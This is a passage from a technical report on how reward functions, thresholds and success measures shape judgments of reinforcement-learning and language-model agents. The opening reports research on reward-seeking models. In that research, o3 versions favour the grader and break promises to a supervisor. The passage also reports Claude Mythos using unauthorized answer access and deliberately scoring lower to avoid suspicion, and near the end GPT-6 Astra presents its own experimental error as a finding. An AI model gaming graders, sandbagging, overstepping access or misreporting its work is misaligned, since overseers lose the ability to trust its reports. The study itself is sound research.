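They then applied the method to four training stages of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

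A further experiment replaced code style, a harmless matter, with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. Some copies had read that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
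|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the larger change is the fall to 9%. It became honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though its documents described leadership as preferring a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, had similar results.

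Training a model to cheat on tests had a related effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

These results come from invented beliefs and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, so they don't measure how today's products behave. Højmark and colleagues collect signs of similar behaviour in newer models, however. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and wrote answers to suit it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR, an evaluation organization, had tested with the same standard set-up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious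 if anyone checks".

A model optimizing for a high grade and one optimizing for helpfulness to the user earn the same return whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so no threshold on return can separate them, even if the reward function is flawless. Højmark and colleagues could tell them apart only by altering the models' beliefs about the grader, which a user looking at a list of scores cannot do.

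## What must a user know about the reward to set a threshold?

A reward function can be flawless and still leave its users unable to choose a sensible threshold. Israelsen and colleagues write that evaluators can apply their framework without knowing the details of an agent's algorithms. That is true of the planning method, which a dispatcher can safely ignore. But when the threshold is in reward units, the evaluator needs to know quite a lot about the reward:

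- which terms it contains and how much each one weighs
- what scale it uses and where zero lies
- how long episodes last, and whether the total is discounted
- what the best possible agent would score, and what a trivial one would
- whether the reported figure includes shaping, clipping or normalization

A mistake about any of these can produce a threshold that almost every agent passes, or one that no agent can reach.

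### The terms and their weights

Gymnasium, the collection of test tasks that includes *Lunar Lander*, also has a simulated two-legged robot. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for this task, the robot should walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Its reward at each step is

$$r = 5\cdot[\text{healthy}] + 1.25\,v - \text{effort} - \text{contact}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and the robot counts as healthy while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The last two terms penalize large torques and hard contacts. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 15 seconds (1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds each).

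A robot that stands still for the whole episode earns 5,000 points in survival bonuses. The effort penalty can subtract at most 272 points per episode, because at each step it is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of 17 torques, each at most 0.4. To earn as much from moving as from staying upright, the robot would have to run at 4 metres per second.

Someone who didn't know about the bonus could easily mistake a score of 5,000 for proof that the robot walks. Ignoring the penalties, even a score of 6,000 could come from either a slow walk at 0.8 metres per second that lasts the full 15 seconds or a run at 4 metres per second that ends in a fall after 9 seconds.

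Other researchers give the same kind of robot different weights. *REvolve* (2024), a study of reward functions written by language models, describes a humanoid reward with a survival bonus of 15 per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps would earn 15,000. In *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the bonus is 2, but the printed formula also subtracts 1 for each foot on the ground, which cancels the bonus when the robot stands on both feet. The robot can still earn up to 0.55 per step for facing its target and staying upright, or 550 over 1,000 steps. A threshold of 5,000 set for one of these rewards would therefore mean something different under the others.

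The right threshold also depends on the version of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these robot tasks, and lists errors that version 5 corrects. Earlier versions gave the survival bonus even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. With the default settings, this adds only 5 points, because the episode ends when the robot falls. Version 4 also had an error that kept the contact penalty at 0, so the same walk can score higher in version 4 than in version 5.

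### Scale and offset

Conlon and colleagues warn that arbitrary rescaling of the reward can drastically alter how to interpret outcome assessment (OA) and how sensitive it is. A short derivation shows when this happens. Suppose somebody multiplies every return by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $b$, and the user changes the threshold in the same way. The new score is

$$\frac{E[aG + b] - (aR^* + b)}{E\,|aG + b - (aR^* + b)|} = \frac{a\,(E[G] - R^*)}{a\,E\,|G - R^*|} = \text{OA}$$

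The constant $b$ cancels within both the numerator and the denominator, and then $a$ cancels between them, so OA and the chance of passing stay the same.

If a user changes each return $R$ to $aR + b$, with $a > 0$, but keeps the threshold at $R^*$, the new score equals the old score at a threshold of $(R^* - b)/a$. For example, an agent that returns −5 or 25 with equal probability has an OA of 0 at a threshold of 10. Doubling its rewards without changing the threshold raises its OA to 1/3, just as lowering the threshold to 5 on the old scale would. With a threshold of 0, doubling the rewards doesn't change the score, but adding a constant can.

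So the warning applies to users who don't know that the scale has changed. Anyone who does know can correct the threshold with one line of arithmetic. Conlon and colleagues have a stronger case when designers tune single terms, which they also mention. Take the doughnut truck that arrives in six steps on three runs out of four and loses its load after three steps on the fourth. At a threshold of 0, its score depends heavily on the penalty for capture:

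| Capture penalty | Return of the failed run | Chance of passing | OA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −800 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | −1,300 | 75% | −0.04 |
| 2,000 | −2,300 | 75% | −0.31 |

In all three rows, the truck drives identically and the threshold corresponds to the same ten-step deadline. Moving the threshold wouldn't undo the difference, because it would change the deadline. A user who sees 0.20 one week and −0.31 the next needs to know that a designer has changed a weight.

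### Episode length and discounting

Adding a constant to every return is harmless, but adding a constant to every *step* may not be. If each step earns an extra $c$ points, an episode of $N$ steps has a new return of

$$G' = G + cN$$

If a designer adds a constant to the reward at every step and all episodes have the same length, as in the surveillance drone's 60-step missions, every return rises by the same amount and the user can raise the threshold to match. When lengths vary, longer episodes gain more. Suppose the designer adds 150 points for each step the doughnut truck spends on the road. A six-step delivery rises from 400 to 1,300 and an eight-step delivery from 200 to 1,400, so the slower delivery now scores higher and no new threshold can restore the old order. The Humanoid's survival bonus is a constant of this kind, so a robot that stands still can outscore one that runs well and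 then falls.

The time limit also affects what a threshold means. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step. Version 1 stops after 500 steps and has a registered threshold of 475, while version 0 stops after 200 steps and has a threshold of 195. An agent that always drops the pole at step 300 gets a perfect score in version 0, because the episode ends before the pole falls, but fails version 1. An older edition of the page gave the thresholds as 500 and 200, the highest possible scores. An agent that averages 480 in version 1 would pass under the current threshold but fail under the older one.

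Cart Pole also has an alternative reward, which gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the agent fails. Its official threshold is 0. An agent might balance the pole for all 500 steps in nine episodes out of ten and drop it at step 250 in the tenth. It would average 475 under the usual reward, which passes that reward's official threshold. Under the alternative reward, it would average −0.1 and fail, because only an agent that never drops the pole can average 0.

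Discounting can put a threshold out of reach. Cart Pole gives 1 point per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a perfect episode is worth about 99.3. Every agent would therefore fail if its discounted value estimate were compared with the threshold of 475. Discounting also shrinks the differences between good episodes, since an episode of 475 steps is worth about 99.2, almost as much as a perfect one.

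With the alternative reward, discounting adds information instead. An agent that drops the pole at step 10 and one that drops it at step 499 both have an undiscounted return of −1, but with a discount factor of 0.99 their returns are −0.91 and −0.007. Training on the discounted return therefore gives an agent a reason to delay the fall, but the undiscounted score would not show that improvement.

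### The best possible agent and the trivial one

For years, Gymnasium's predecessor had two thresholds that no agent could reach. Both were for Frozen Lake, a game in which a character crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its average return is its chance of success. The thresholds were 0.78 on the small map and 0.99 on the large one. In *FrozenLake*, a correction to the software, ZhiqingXiao (2021) calculated that the best possible agent averages only about 0.74 and 0.91.

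The calculation works backwards from the time limit. For every square on the map, it finds the action with the best chance of reaching the goal when only one step remains. It uses those chances to find the best action with two steps left, and repeats this up to 100 steps on the small map. This requires the exact probability of every slip, which a user rarely knows for a real task. A cruder substitute is the best return anybody has achieved, although a better agent may later exceed it.

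EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the documentation of another software package, now lists a threshold of 0.7 for the small map. Even this figure applies only to the standard settings, because users can change both the rewards and the chance of moving in the intended direction, which is one in three by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*. If a user made the goal worth 10 points and kept the threshold at 0.7, an agent that succeeded 7% of the time would pass.

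At the other end of the scale, the user needs to know what an agent scores with no skill at all. Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, provides an unusually complete guide to one reward. Wolf's agents make one decision a year in a simplified model of the climate and the economy. They can slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or do nothing. The aim is a "green" state with a growing economy that runs on renewables. The reward at each step grows with the distance from a set of environmental and economic limits, and the returns come out as follows:

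| Result | Return |
|---|---|
| Reaches the green state | 400 to 750 |
| Ends in stagnation on fossil fuels | About 100 |
| Crosses a limit | 15 to 80 |
| Average for random decisions | 17 |

This table lets a reader interpret an average of 300, which Wolf takes to mean that the agent reaches the green state about once every two episodes. Without the table, a reader could mistake 300 for a mediocre score that the agent gets every time, although hardly any episode scores 300.

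But the figure for random decisions holds only for the conditions in which Wolf measured it. In another experiment, Wolf varied the model's parameters randomly between episodes. At the highest level of variation, random decisions averaged about 200 and the trained agents only about 230. A threshold of 150 would comfortably exclude random decisions in the original model but not in the altered one.

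Wolf also tried two other reward functions. One reduced the reward for each step on which the agent intervened in the economy. The other gave 1 point for reaching the green state, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise. Since the returns were no longer comparable, Wolf switched to a success rate, the share of all training episodes that ended in the green state. For DQN, the simplest of the four learning algorithms, the results were:

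| Reward function | Approximate average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the limits | 300 | 59% |
| Distance, with a cost for intervening | 250 | 49% |
| Success or failure only | 0.2 | 43% |

The success rate makes the three rows comparable, but users must also know how it is defined. Another algorithm, PPO, earned the highest returns under the first reward, about 400, but its success rate was 60%, below the 65% of a more elaborate version of DQN that earned 300 to 350. Wolf explains that PPO learned more slowly and that the success rate includes episodes from the start of training. A user who wants to know how often the finished agent succeeds would have to test it after training.

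Agents trained on the first reward inflated their returns by slowing the economy even when they were close to the green state. Wolf believes they did this to stay in the simulation longer and collect more reward. When interventions carried a penalty, the DQN agents mostly stopped doing this. A 100% success rate was probably impossible, because from some starting points with high carbon and high economic output, every trained agent crossed the carbon limit.

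### Shaping, clipping and normalization

A reported score may include points that have nothing to do with the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The answer is potential-based shaping, which pays the agent for changes in the potential $\Phi$ of its state. Over an episode, the discounted extras add up to

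$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential of all end states to 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions can't change this total, so the best policy stays the best. The threshold on the discounted return has to move by the same amount.

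This tidy correction breaks down when the agent trains on discounted rewards and the user judges it on the plain sum, as is usual. With end states at 0, the undiscounted extras come to

$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi(s_t)$$

The second part depends on the route. The doughnut truck's potential is −50 per remaining junction and the discount factor is 0.95, so each step the truck spends four junctions away adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 points to its reported score. The shaping is still safe for training, but the score includes a small bonus for taking longer. No single change to the threshold can remove that bonus, so the user has to ask for the return without the shaping.

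*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have relied on simpler shaping that isn't potential-based and so isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to such rewards, and proved that any shaping that isn't potential-based can change the best policy in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. When the shaping isn't potential-based, the user can't calculate a correction from the starting state and has to know the shaping terms.

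*Lunar Lander* is a good case to work through because its program is public. In *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an earlier version, the potential is

$$\Phi = -100\cdot\text{distance} - 100\cdot\text{speed} - 100\cdot|\text{tilt}| + 10\cdot\text{legs on the ground}$$

The program pays out the change in this potential at each step, without a discount factor. The undiscounted extras therefore depend only on the start and the end. The lander starts 1.41 units from the pad, so its potential is about −141 if it is hardly moving. At rest on the pad with both legs down, the potential is 20. The descent is therefore worth about 161 points, and a comment in the code puts the fuel for a typical landing at about 30. With 100 points for coming to rest, the total is 231. (The older documentation from Gymnasium values the descent at about 100 to 140 points, without the legs.)

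The calculation shows that whether a landing reaches the 200-point threshold depends partly on chance. Each episode begins with a random push, and the lander earns points for losing the speed that the push gave it. A lander that starts at a speed of 0.5 in the program's units scores 50 points more than one that starts at rest and lands equally well.

The lander also doesn't have to hit the pad. According to Gymnasium's current page, it gets the final 100 points for coming to rest anywhere. Only terms in the shaping favour the pad, and they are weak. The flags stand 0.2 units either side of the centre. A lander that comes to rest on level ground 0.3 units from the centre loses 30 points for the distance and finishes with 201, which passes.

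Separate totals for each part of the reward are more useful here than a score without shaping, which would leave out the pad entirely. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the task, reports four totals: one for landing or crashing, one for shaping and two for fuel.

Clipping does more damage than shaping because it can reverse the order of episodes. It replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0.0* gives an example that keeps rewards between −1 and 3. For the doughnut truck, this range would change the reward to −1 for each step, 3 for an arrival and −1 for a capture. A delivery after six steps would then score −3 instead of 400, which is lower than the score for a capture after one step, −2 instead of −1,100.

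Normalization usually divides rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary. This keeps training stable, but the divisor changes as the agent learns. An episode with a raw return of 200 might appear as 4 early in training, when the divisor is 50, and as 2.5 later, when it is 80. The same raw return would then pass a fixed threshold of 3 early in training but fail it later. Training can use clipped and normalized rewards as long as the program also records the raw ones for the user.

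### Can explanations give users this knowledge?

Few users will read source code, so researchers have tested whether explanations can help. The most relevant early experiment is in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, by Anderson and colleagues, who had 124 non-specialists watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing the agent's predicted rewards of each type, another saw maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers scored how well participants understood the agent's decisions. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The reward bars alone may have helped a little, but the experiment didn't establish that.

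*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* reports two user studies in which participants had to work out what different agents prioritised most. A breakdown of the reward generally helped more than a summary of each agent's behaviour in important situations, but the summaries gave some additional help when the agents' priorities were nearly the same.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations with Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared several ways of explaining a reward function. People understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload as its number of features grew. Telling them the feature weights directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. However, complete information also increased the workload, and a simplified description was a good compromise for complex rewards.

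That is encouraging for a reward like Cart Pole's, which fits in one sentence, but less so for *Lunar Lander*, where the weights are public but users must do some arithmetic to discover that a lander can pass without reaching the pad. People can also know the weights without knowing what they add up to. The experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty chose every number themselves, and most still didn't mention that rewards accumulate. None of these studies asked people to set a success threshold, so there is no direct evidence that any explanation helps them choose a better one.

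### Describing the worst pass and the best failure

A user can test a threshold without following every derivation. The test is to describe the worst episode that would pass and the best one that would fail, in terms of what happens and not of points. For three of the tasks above, with a threshold of 6,000 for the Humanoid and a top speed of 4 metres per second, the answers look roughly like this:

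| Task and threshold | Worst episode that passes | Best episode that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 475 | Drops the pole at step 475 | Drops the pole at step 474 |
| Humanoid, 6,000 | Runs, then falls after about nine seconds | Walks at 0.7 metres per second for 15 seconds without falling |
| *Lunar Lander*, 200 | Comes to rest outside the flags | Lands perfectly on the pad after more than four seconds of main-engine thrust |

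(The last row assumes that the initial push adds nothing. A perfect landing is then worth 261 points before fuel, and 204 frames of main-engine thrust at 0.3 points each bring it below 200.)

In Cart Pole, the two episodes are almost the same and the one that passes is slightly better, so the threshold works as it should. A user who wants a stricter or looser standard can raise or lower the threshold. In the other two tasks, many users would prefer the episode that fails. No threshold can fix that, because the worse episode has the higher return, as with the surveillance drone that crashed after four targets. The user then needs a different reward, or separate requirements for falling and for landing on the pad.

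If users can't describe the two episodes from the reward function, they can ask the designer to sort a few hundred simulated runs by return and show them the runs just above and just below the threshold. This takes a few minutes and requires no mathematics. But the runs show only how the current agent behaves, and a retrained agent may find a worse way to pass.

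## Can success be defined on outcomes instead of reward?

A drone's supervisor can define success as photographing three sites and finishing with 40% of the battery left. Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) is a confidence score for success defined this way. Like outcome assessment (OA), it weighs how far results land above and below a threshold, but it measures facts about the episode instead of reward. GOA only changes how people judge the drone, which still chooses its actions by reward.

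In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) computed both scores for a simulated surveillance drone and called GOA the "more intuitive" one. A battery charge is easier to picture than a number of reward points. But GOA requires decisions that OA doesn't, and they can change the assessment just as the choice of reward weights can.

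### From simulated flights to a verbal label

Conlon and colleagues compute GOA from a set of simulated episodes in five steps:

1. The user picks an outcome, such as the number of targets visited, and the computer records its value for each flight.
2. The computer sorts the values into classes. A class can hold a single value, such as three targets, or a range, such as 10% to 20% of the battery.
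3. The user ranks the classes, and each gets a whole number $z$, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the time to the first target, the shortest time gets the highest number.
4. The user sets $z^*$, the lowest acceptable class.
5. The computer calculates a score from −1 to 1 and turns it into a verbal label.

The score comes from two averages, the discrete versions of OA's partial moments:

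$$\text{DUPM} = \sum_{z \ge z^*} (z - z^* + 1)\,P(z) \qquad \text{DLPM} = \sum_{z < z^*} (z^* - z)\,P(z)$$

$$\text{GOA} = \frac{\text{DUPM} - \text{DLPM}}{\text{DUPM} + \text{DLPM}}$$

Here $P(z)$ is the share of flights in class $z$. The first average measures how far flights succeed, and the second measures how far they fall short.

The +1 in the first average is new. Without it, a flight in the lowest acceptable class would add nothing to the score, even though it is a success. If the user asked for three targets and every flight visited exactly three, both averages would be 0 and the score would be 0 divided by 0. With the +1, the score is 1. A flight in the lowest acceptable class now counts as much as a flight that fails by one class.

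Scores up to −0.5 are "very bad", scores from 0.2 to 0.5 are "good", and scores above 0.5 are "very good". "Fair" means an even chance. Conlon and colleagues put the boundary between "bad" and "fair" at −0.1 in one place and −0.2 in another, so a score of −0.15 could be either.

### Fifty simulated flights

Conlon and colleagues tried GOA on the 60-second mission with six targets. They simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The drone always started from the same place with a full battery, but its initial direction and speed varied. (The printed list gives two of the targets the same position, which is probably a misprint.)

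| Outcome | Calm wind, mean and standard deviation | Adverse wind, mean and standard deviation | Supervisor's question | Label in calm wind | Label in adverse wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52%, 23 | 27%, 23 | At least 40%? | Very good | Very bad |
| Time to first target | 17 s, 4 | 16 s, 8 | Within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Targets visited | 3, 0 | 2.5, 1 | Three or more? | Very good | Fair |

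In calm air, the drone flew smoothly to the three targets on its left or the three on its right. In wind, it wandered and visited between zero and four targets. The label for four or more targets was "very bad" in both conditions.

The battery result is the strongest argument for judging outcomes directly. The drone's reward, as printed, ignores the remaining charge, so no threshold on the return could have shown how much extra power the drone uses in wind. The flight records include the charge, and GOA can use it.

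Extra questions also take little time to answer. Simulating a set of flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop, but analysing them took about half a millisecond, so a supervisor who asks about four targets and gets "very bad" can immediately ask about three.

Conlon and colleagues describe "very good" as a high certainty of success. If the battery levels in calm wind roughly follow a bell curve with the published mean and spread, about 70% of flights would finish with at least 40% of the battery, and GOA would be about 0.59, which counts as "very good". Many supervisors would probably not call a 30% chance of failure a high certainty of success.

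The question about the first target has a different problem, because Conlon and colleagues don't explain what time they recorded for flights in the wind that never reached a target. Suppose the deadline is 20 seconds, 24 flights arrive at 15 seconds, and one never arrives. Leaving out the flight that never arrives gives a score of 1. Recording it as 60 seconds gives 0.57, because it misses the deadline by 40 classes. Conlon and colleagues report a score of 1 for every deadline after 20 seconds, but they also mention flights that may not reach a target until the last few seconds of the mission. A single late flight would keep the score below 1, so the two statements can't both be exact.

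### How the choice of classes changes the score

Conlon and colleagues give each number of targets its own class, which looks like the obvious choice. They don't publish the individual counts for adverse wind, but the following made-up set of 25 flights fits their mean and spread:

| Targets visited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

The supervisor asks for three targets. Eleven flights meet that minimum exactly and three exceed it by one, so the successes add up to 11 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 17. The failures add up to 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 16. GOA is therefore (17 − 16)/(17 + 16) = 1/33, or about 0.03, which is labelled "fair". Dividing both sums by 25, the number of flights, wouldn't change the result.

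Now suppose the supervisor regards any flight with fewer than three targets as a failed mission and puts 0, 1 and 2 in one class. Each of the 11 failures then falls short by one class. The score becomes (17 − 11)/(17 + 11) = 6/28, or 0.21, and the label changes to "good". Other classes give other scores for the same flights:

| Classes | Successes | Failures | GOA | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 16 | 0.03 | Fair |
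| 0 to 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 11 | 0.21 | Good |
| 0 to 2, 3 to 4 | 14 | 11 | 0.12 | Fair |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 to 4 | 14 | 16 | −0.07 | Fair |
| 0, 1, 2, "2 and a near miss", 3, 4 | 17 | 27 | −0.23 | Bad |

The last row adds a class that contains no flights. The empty class still lowers the score because it puts every failed flight one class further from the threshold.

In every row, 14 of the 25 flights visit at least three targets. The scores differ because the formula subtracts class numbers as if they were amounts, although a ranking only puts outcomes in order. With one class per target, a flight that visits no targets counts three times as heavily as a flight that visits two. Merging the classes makes the two flights count equally. The class numbers therefore act as weights, like the 10 points per target in the drone's reward function, but they are harder to notice because they aren't labeled as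 weights.

One of Conlon and colleagues' own objections to OA is that its weights need not match what users value. The same objection applies to GOA whenever it has more than two classes. With only two classes, pass and fail, GOA has no hidden weights, but the supervisor could just as well read a plain count such as "14 of 25 flights".

### Several requirements at once

The drone's supervisor probably wants each flight to visit enough targets and finish with enough battery. Conlon and colleagues score each outcome separately, which doesn't determine how often one flight meets both requirements. In the example above, 14 of 25 flights visit three targets. If 7 of the 25 finish with at least 40% of the battery, anywhere from 0 to 7 flights could do both. Multiplying the two shares gives about 16%, or four flights, but this is valid only if the outcomes are independent. They may well not be,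 since a drone that visits more targets might use more power.

The simplest solution is to count the simulated flights that meet every requirement, which takes no extra simulation. But a long list of requirements can make a good agent look unreliable. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 95% of the time meets all ten only about 60% of the time, and the supervisor may care much less about some requirements than others.

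Ranked classes can also combine outcomes without adding them up. A supervisor could rank flights like this:

| Class | Flight |
|---|---|
| 4 | No crash, three or more targets, at least 40% of the battery |
| 3 | No crash, three or more targets, less battery |
| 2 | No crash, fewer than three targets |
| 1 | Crash, whatever else happened |

When $z^*$ is 3, a safe flight with three targets passes and a crashed flight with four fails. No threshold on the drone's return could produce both results. The supervisor has to decide in advance which requirement takes priority, but can express that decision in four lines.

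Someone also has to choose the outcomes. Israelsen and colleagues leave the standard to an evaluator outside the agent. In the drone study, the researchers picked three outcomes they expected an operator to care about. They describe the mission's goal as visiting targets while conserving the battery and keeping a safe altitude, but altitude is not among the three outcomes. A drone that reached its first target after 15 seconds, visited three in all, and hit the ground with half its battery left would pass all three of the supervisor's questions. The reward function penalizes time on the ground, though only slightly, so it includes something that the list of outcomes leaves out.

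This is easy to fix because the flight records include altitude. But a list of outcomes covers only what its writers thought to include. An operator knows what the mission needs, and an engineer is more likely to know the strange ways a learned controller can fail, so it seems sensible to involve both in writing the list.

### Success rates for a robot arm

Some researchers already use reward only for training and judge the trained agent by how often it succeeds. Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, includes closing a drawer, opening a door and moving an object to a goal. Its standard measure is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks.

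Defining success on outcomes turned out to be useful when Meta-World's reward functions changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that a new set of rewards had replaced the original at some point, and that later papers compared results from both. In the task of picking up an object and placing it, the original reward reaches about 1200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. A 70% success rate means the same thing in both versions, even though their average returns aren't comparable.

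But the reward still affects how well the agents learn. McLean and colleagues trained three methods on ten tasks with each set of rewards:

| Method | Published success rate | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization is well behind the other two methods in the published figures, but it comes first when all three train on the new reward. Its published figure closely matches its result on the old reward, so it probably trailed in the earlier comparison because it had the harder reward to learn from.

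A success rate is therefore a fair description of a trained agent, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the learning method. It is also an average over tasks, so an agent with a rate of 50% might succeed half the time at every task, or always succeed at half the tasks and never at the rest. The second pattern is realistic. When McLean and colleagues put together a new set of 25 tasks, they chose 12 that an agent trained on all 50 had solved and 13 that it had not. For someone who only needs an agent to close drawers, the success rate on that task is more useful than the average.

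### Partial credit and pass marks for language models

Tasks for language-model agents often come with a list of checks, such as automated tests of a program. A developer can report the share of checks that the agent passes, or count the task as a success only if it passes all of them. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write the two scores as

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j \qquad r_{\text{pass}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_1 = \dots = c_M = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

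Here $M$ is the number of checks and $c_j$ is 1 if the agent passes check $j$ and 0 if it fails.

Partial credit and success rate can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent passes nine of the ten checks on every task, and another passes all ten on 70% of tasks and none on the rest. The first has higher partial credit, 90% to 70%, but never completes a task.

The gap between average partial credit and the completion rate is wider on long tasks. If an agent passes each check with an independent probability of 90%, its average partial credit is 90% for any number of checks. But it completes 59% of tasks with five checks and only 12% of tasks with twenty.

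*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, scores its 108 tasks by both partial credit and full completion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes and none of the 17 that would take more than about two and three-quarter hours. Overall, it completed 15 of the 108, or 14%. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 72.6% on the same test. That score can be compared with the 14% only if it also measures completed tasks rather than partial credit.

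The right score depends on whether an unfinished task is worth anything. Three photographs out of six are useful to the drone's supervisor. A program that fails one test in ten may be useless or may need only a small correction.

Pu and colleagues argue against partial credit in training. An agent can pass some tests while its whole approach is wrong, and rewarding it can reinforce that approach. The usual defence of partial credit is that an agent trained with a pass mark learns nothing when every attempt fails, because the training method Pu and colleagues use learns from differences between attempts at the same task. Their answer is to make more attempts. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts has a 34% chance of including at least one success, while a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

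They trained a small open model with this method on everyday tasks in simulated apps. The model reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026, completing 86.9% of the standard tasks. So partial credit isn't always necessary for learning, at least when developers can run many attempts. With this reward, the average return is the share of tasks that the agent completes, so judging by reward is the same as judging by outcome.

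### Where the pass mark comes from

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no natural end point. METR, an evaluation organization, handles such tasks by comparing agents with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) converts each continuous score into a pass or a fail. In the HCAST task collection, the pass mark is the target score that human testers were trying to reach. In the RE-Bench collection, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

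These pass marks have a meaning that a round number like 200 points lacks, but they are not equally demanding. If the pass mark is an average of human scores, some of the human runs must also have missed it, unless they all scored the same. HCAST, by contrast, used its target to decide which human runs counted as successful.

METR's current collection has about 230 tasks, and models typically attempt each one eight times, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR uses the passes and fails to estimate a model's "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. This adds a second threshold, on the success rate. A user who needs the agent to succeed nine times in ten has to consider shorter tasks.

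The person who needs the work can also set the pass mark. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to use in practice. One task was to move an article from a document to two websites. The agent transferred some of it but made serious mistakes with the footnotes, so it failed by this standard, although it would have earned a fair amount of credit on a generous checklist.

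Epoch AI, a research group, later expanded this into a set of tests based on its staff's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It still calls this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

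The 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. One such mistake can make an experiment worthless even if the experiment meets most of the requirements.

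The pattern held for newer models. Hong (2026) tested six of them in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

But that result sounds worse than it is. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the ones that remain. The average grade is more informative here because it shows whether the models are getting closer to passing.

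Pass marks can show progress too if enough tasks remain in the test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an agent's work on a freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A client could reasonably conclude that agents were improving fast and that most projects still needed a person.

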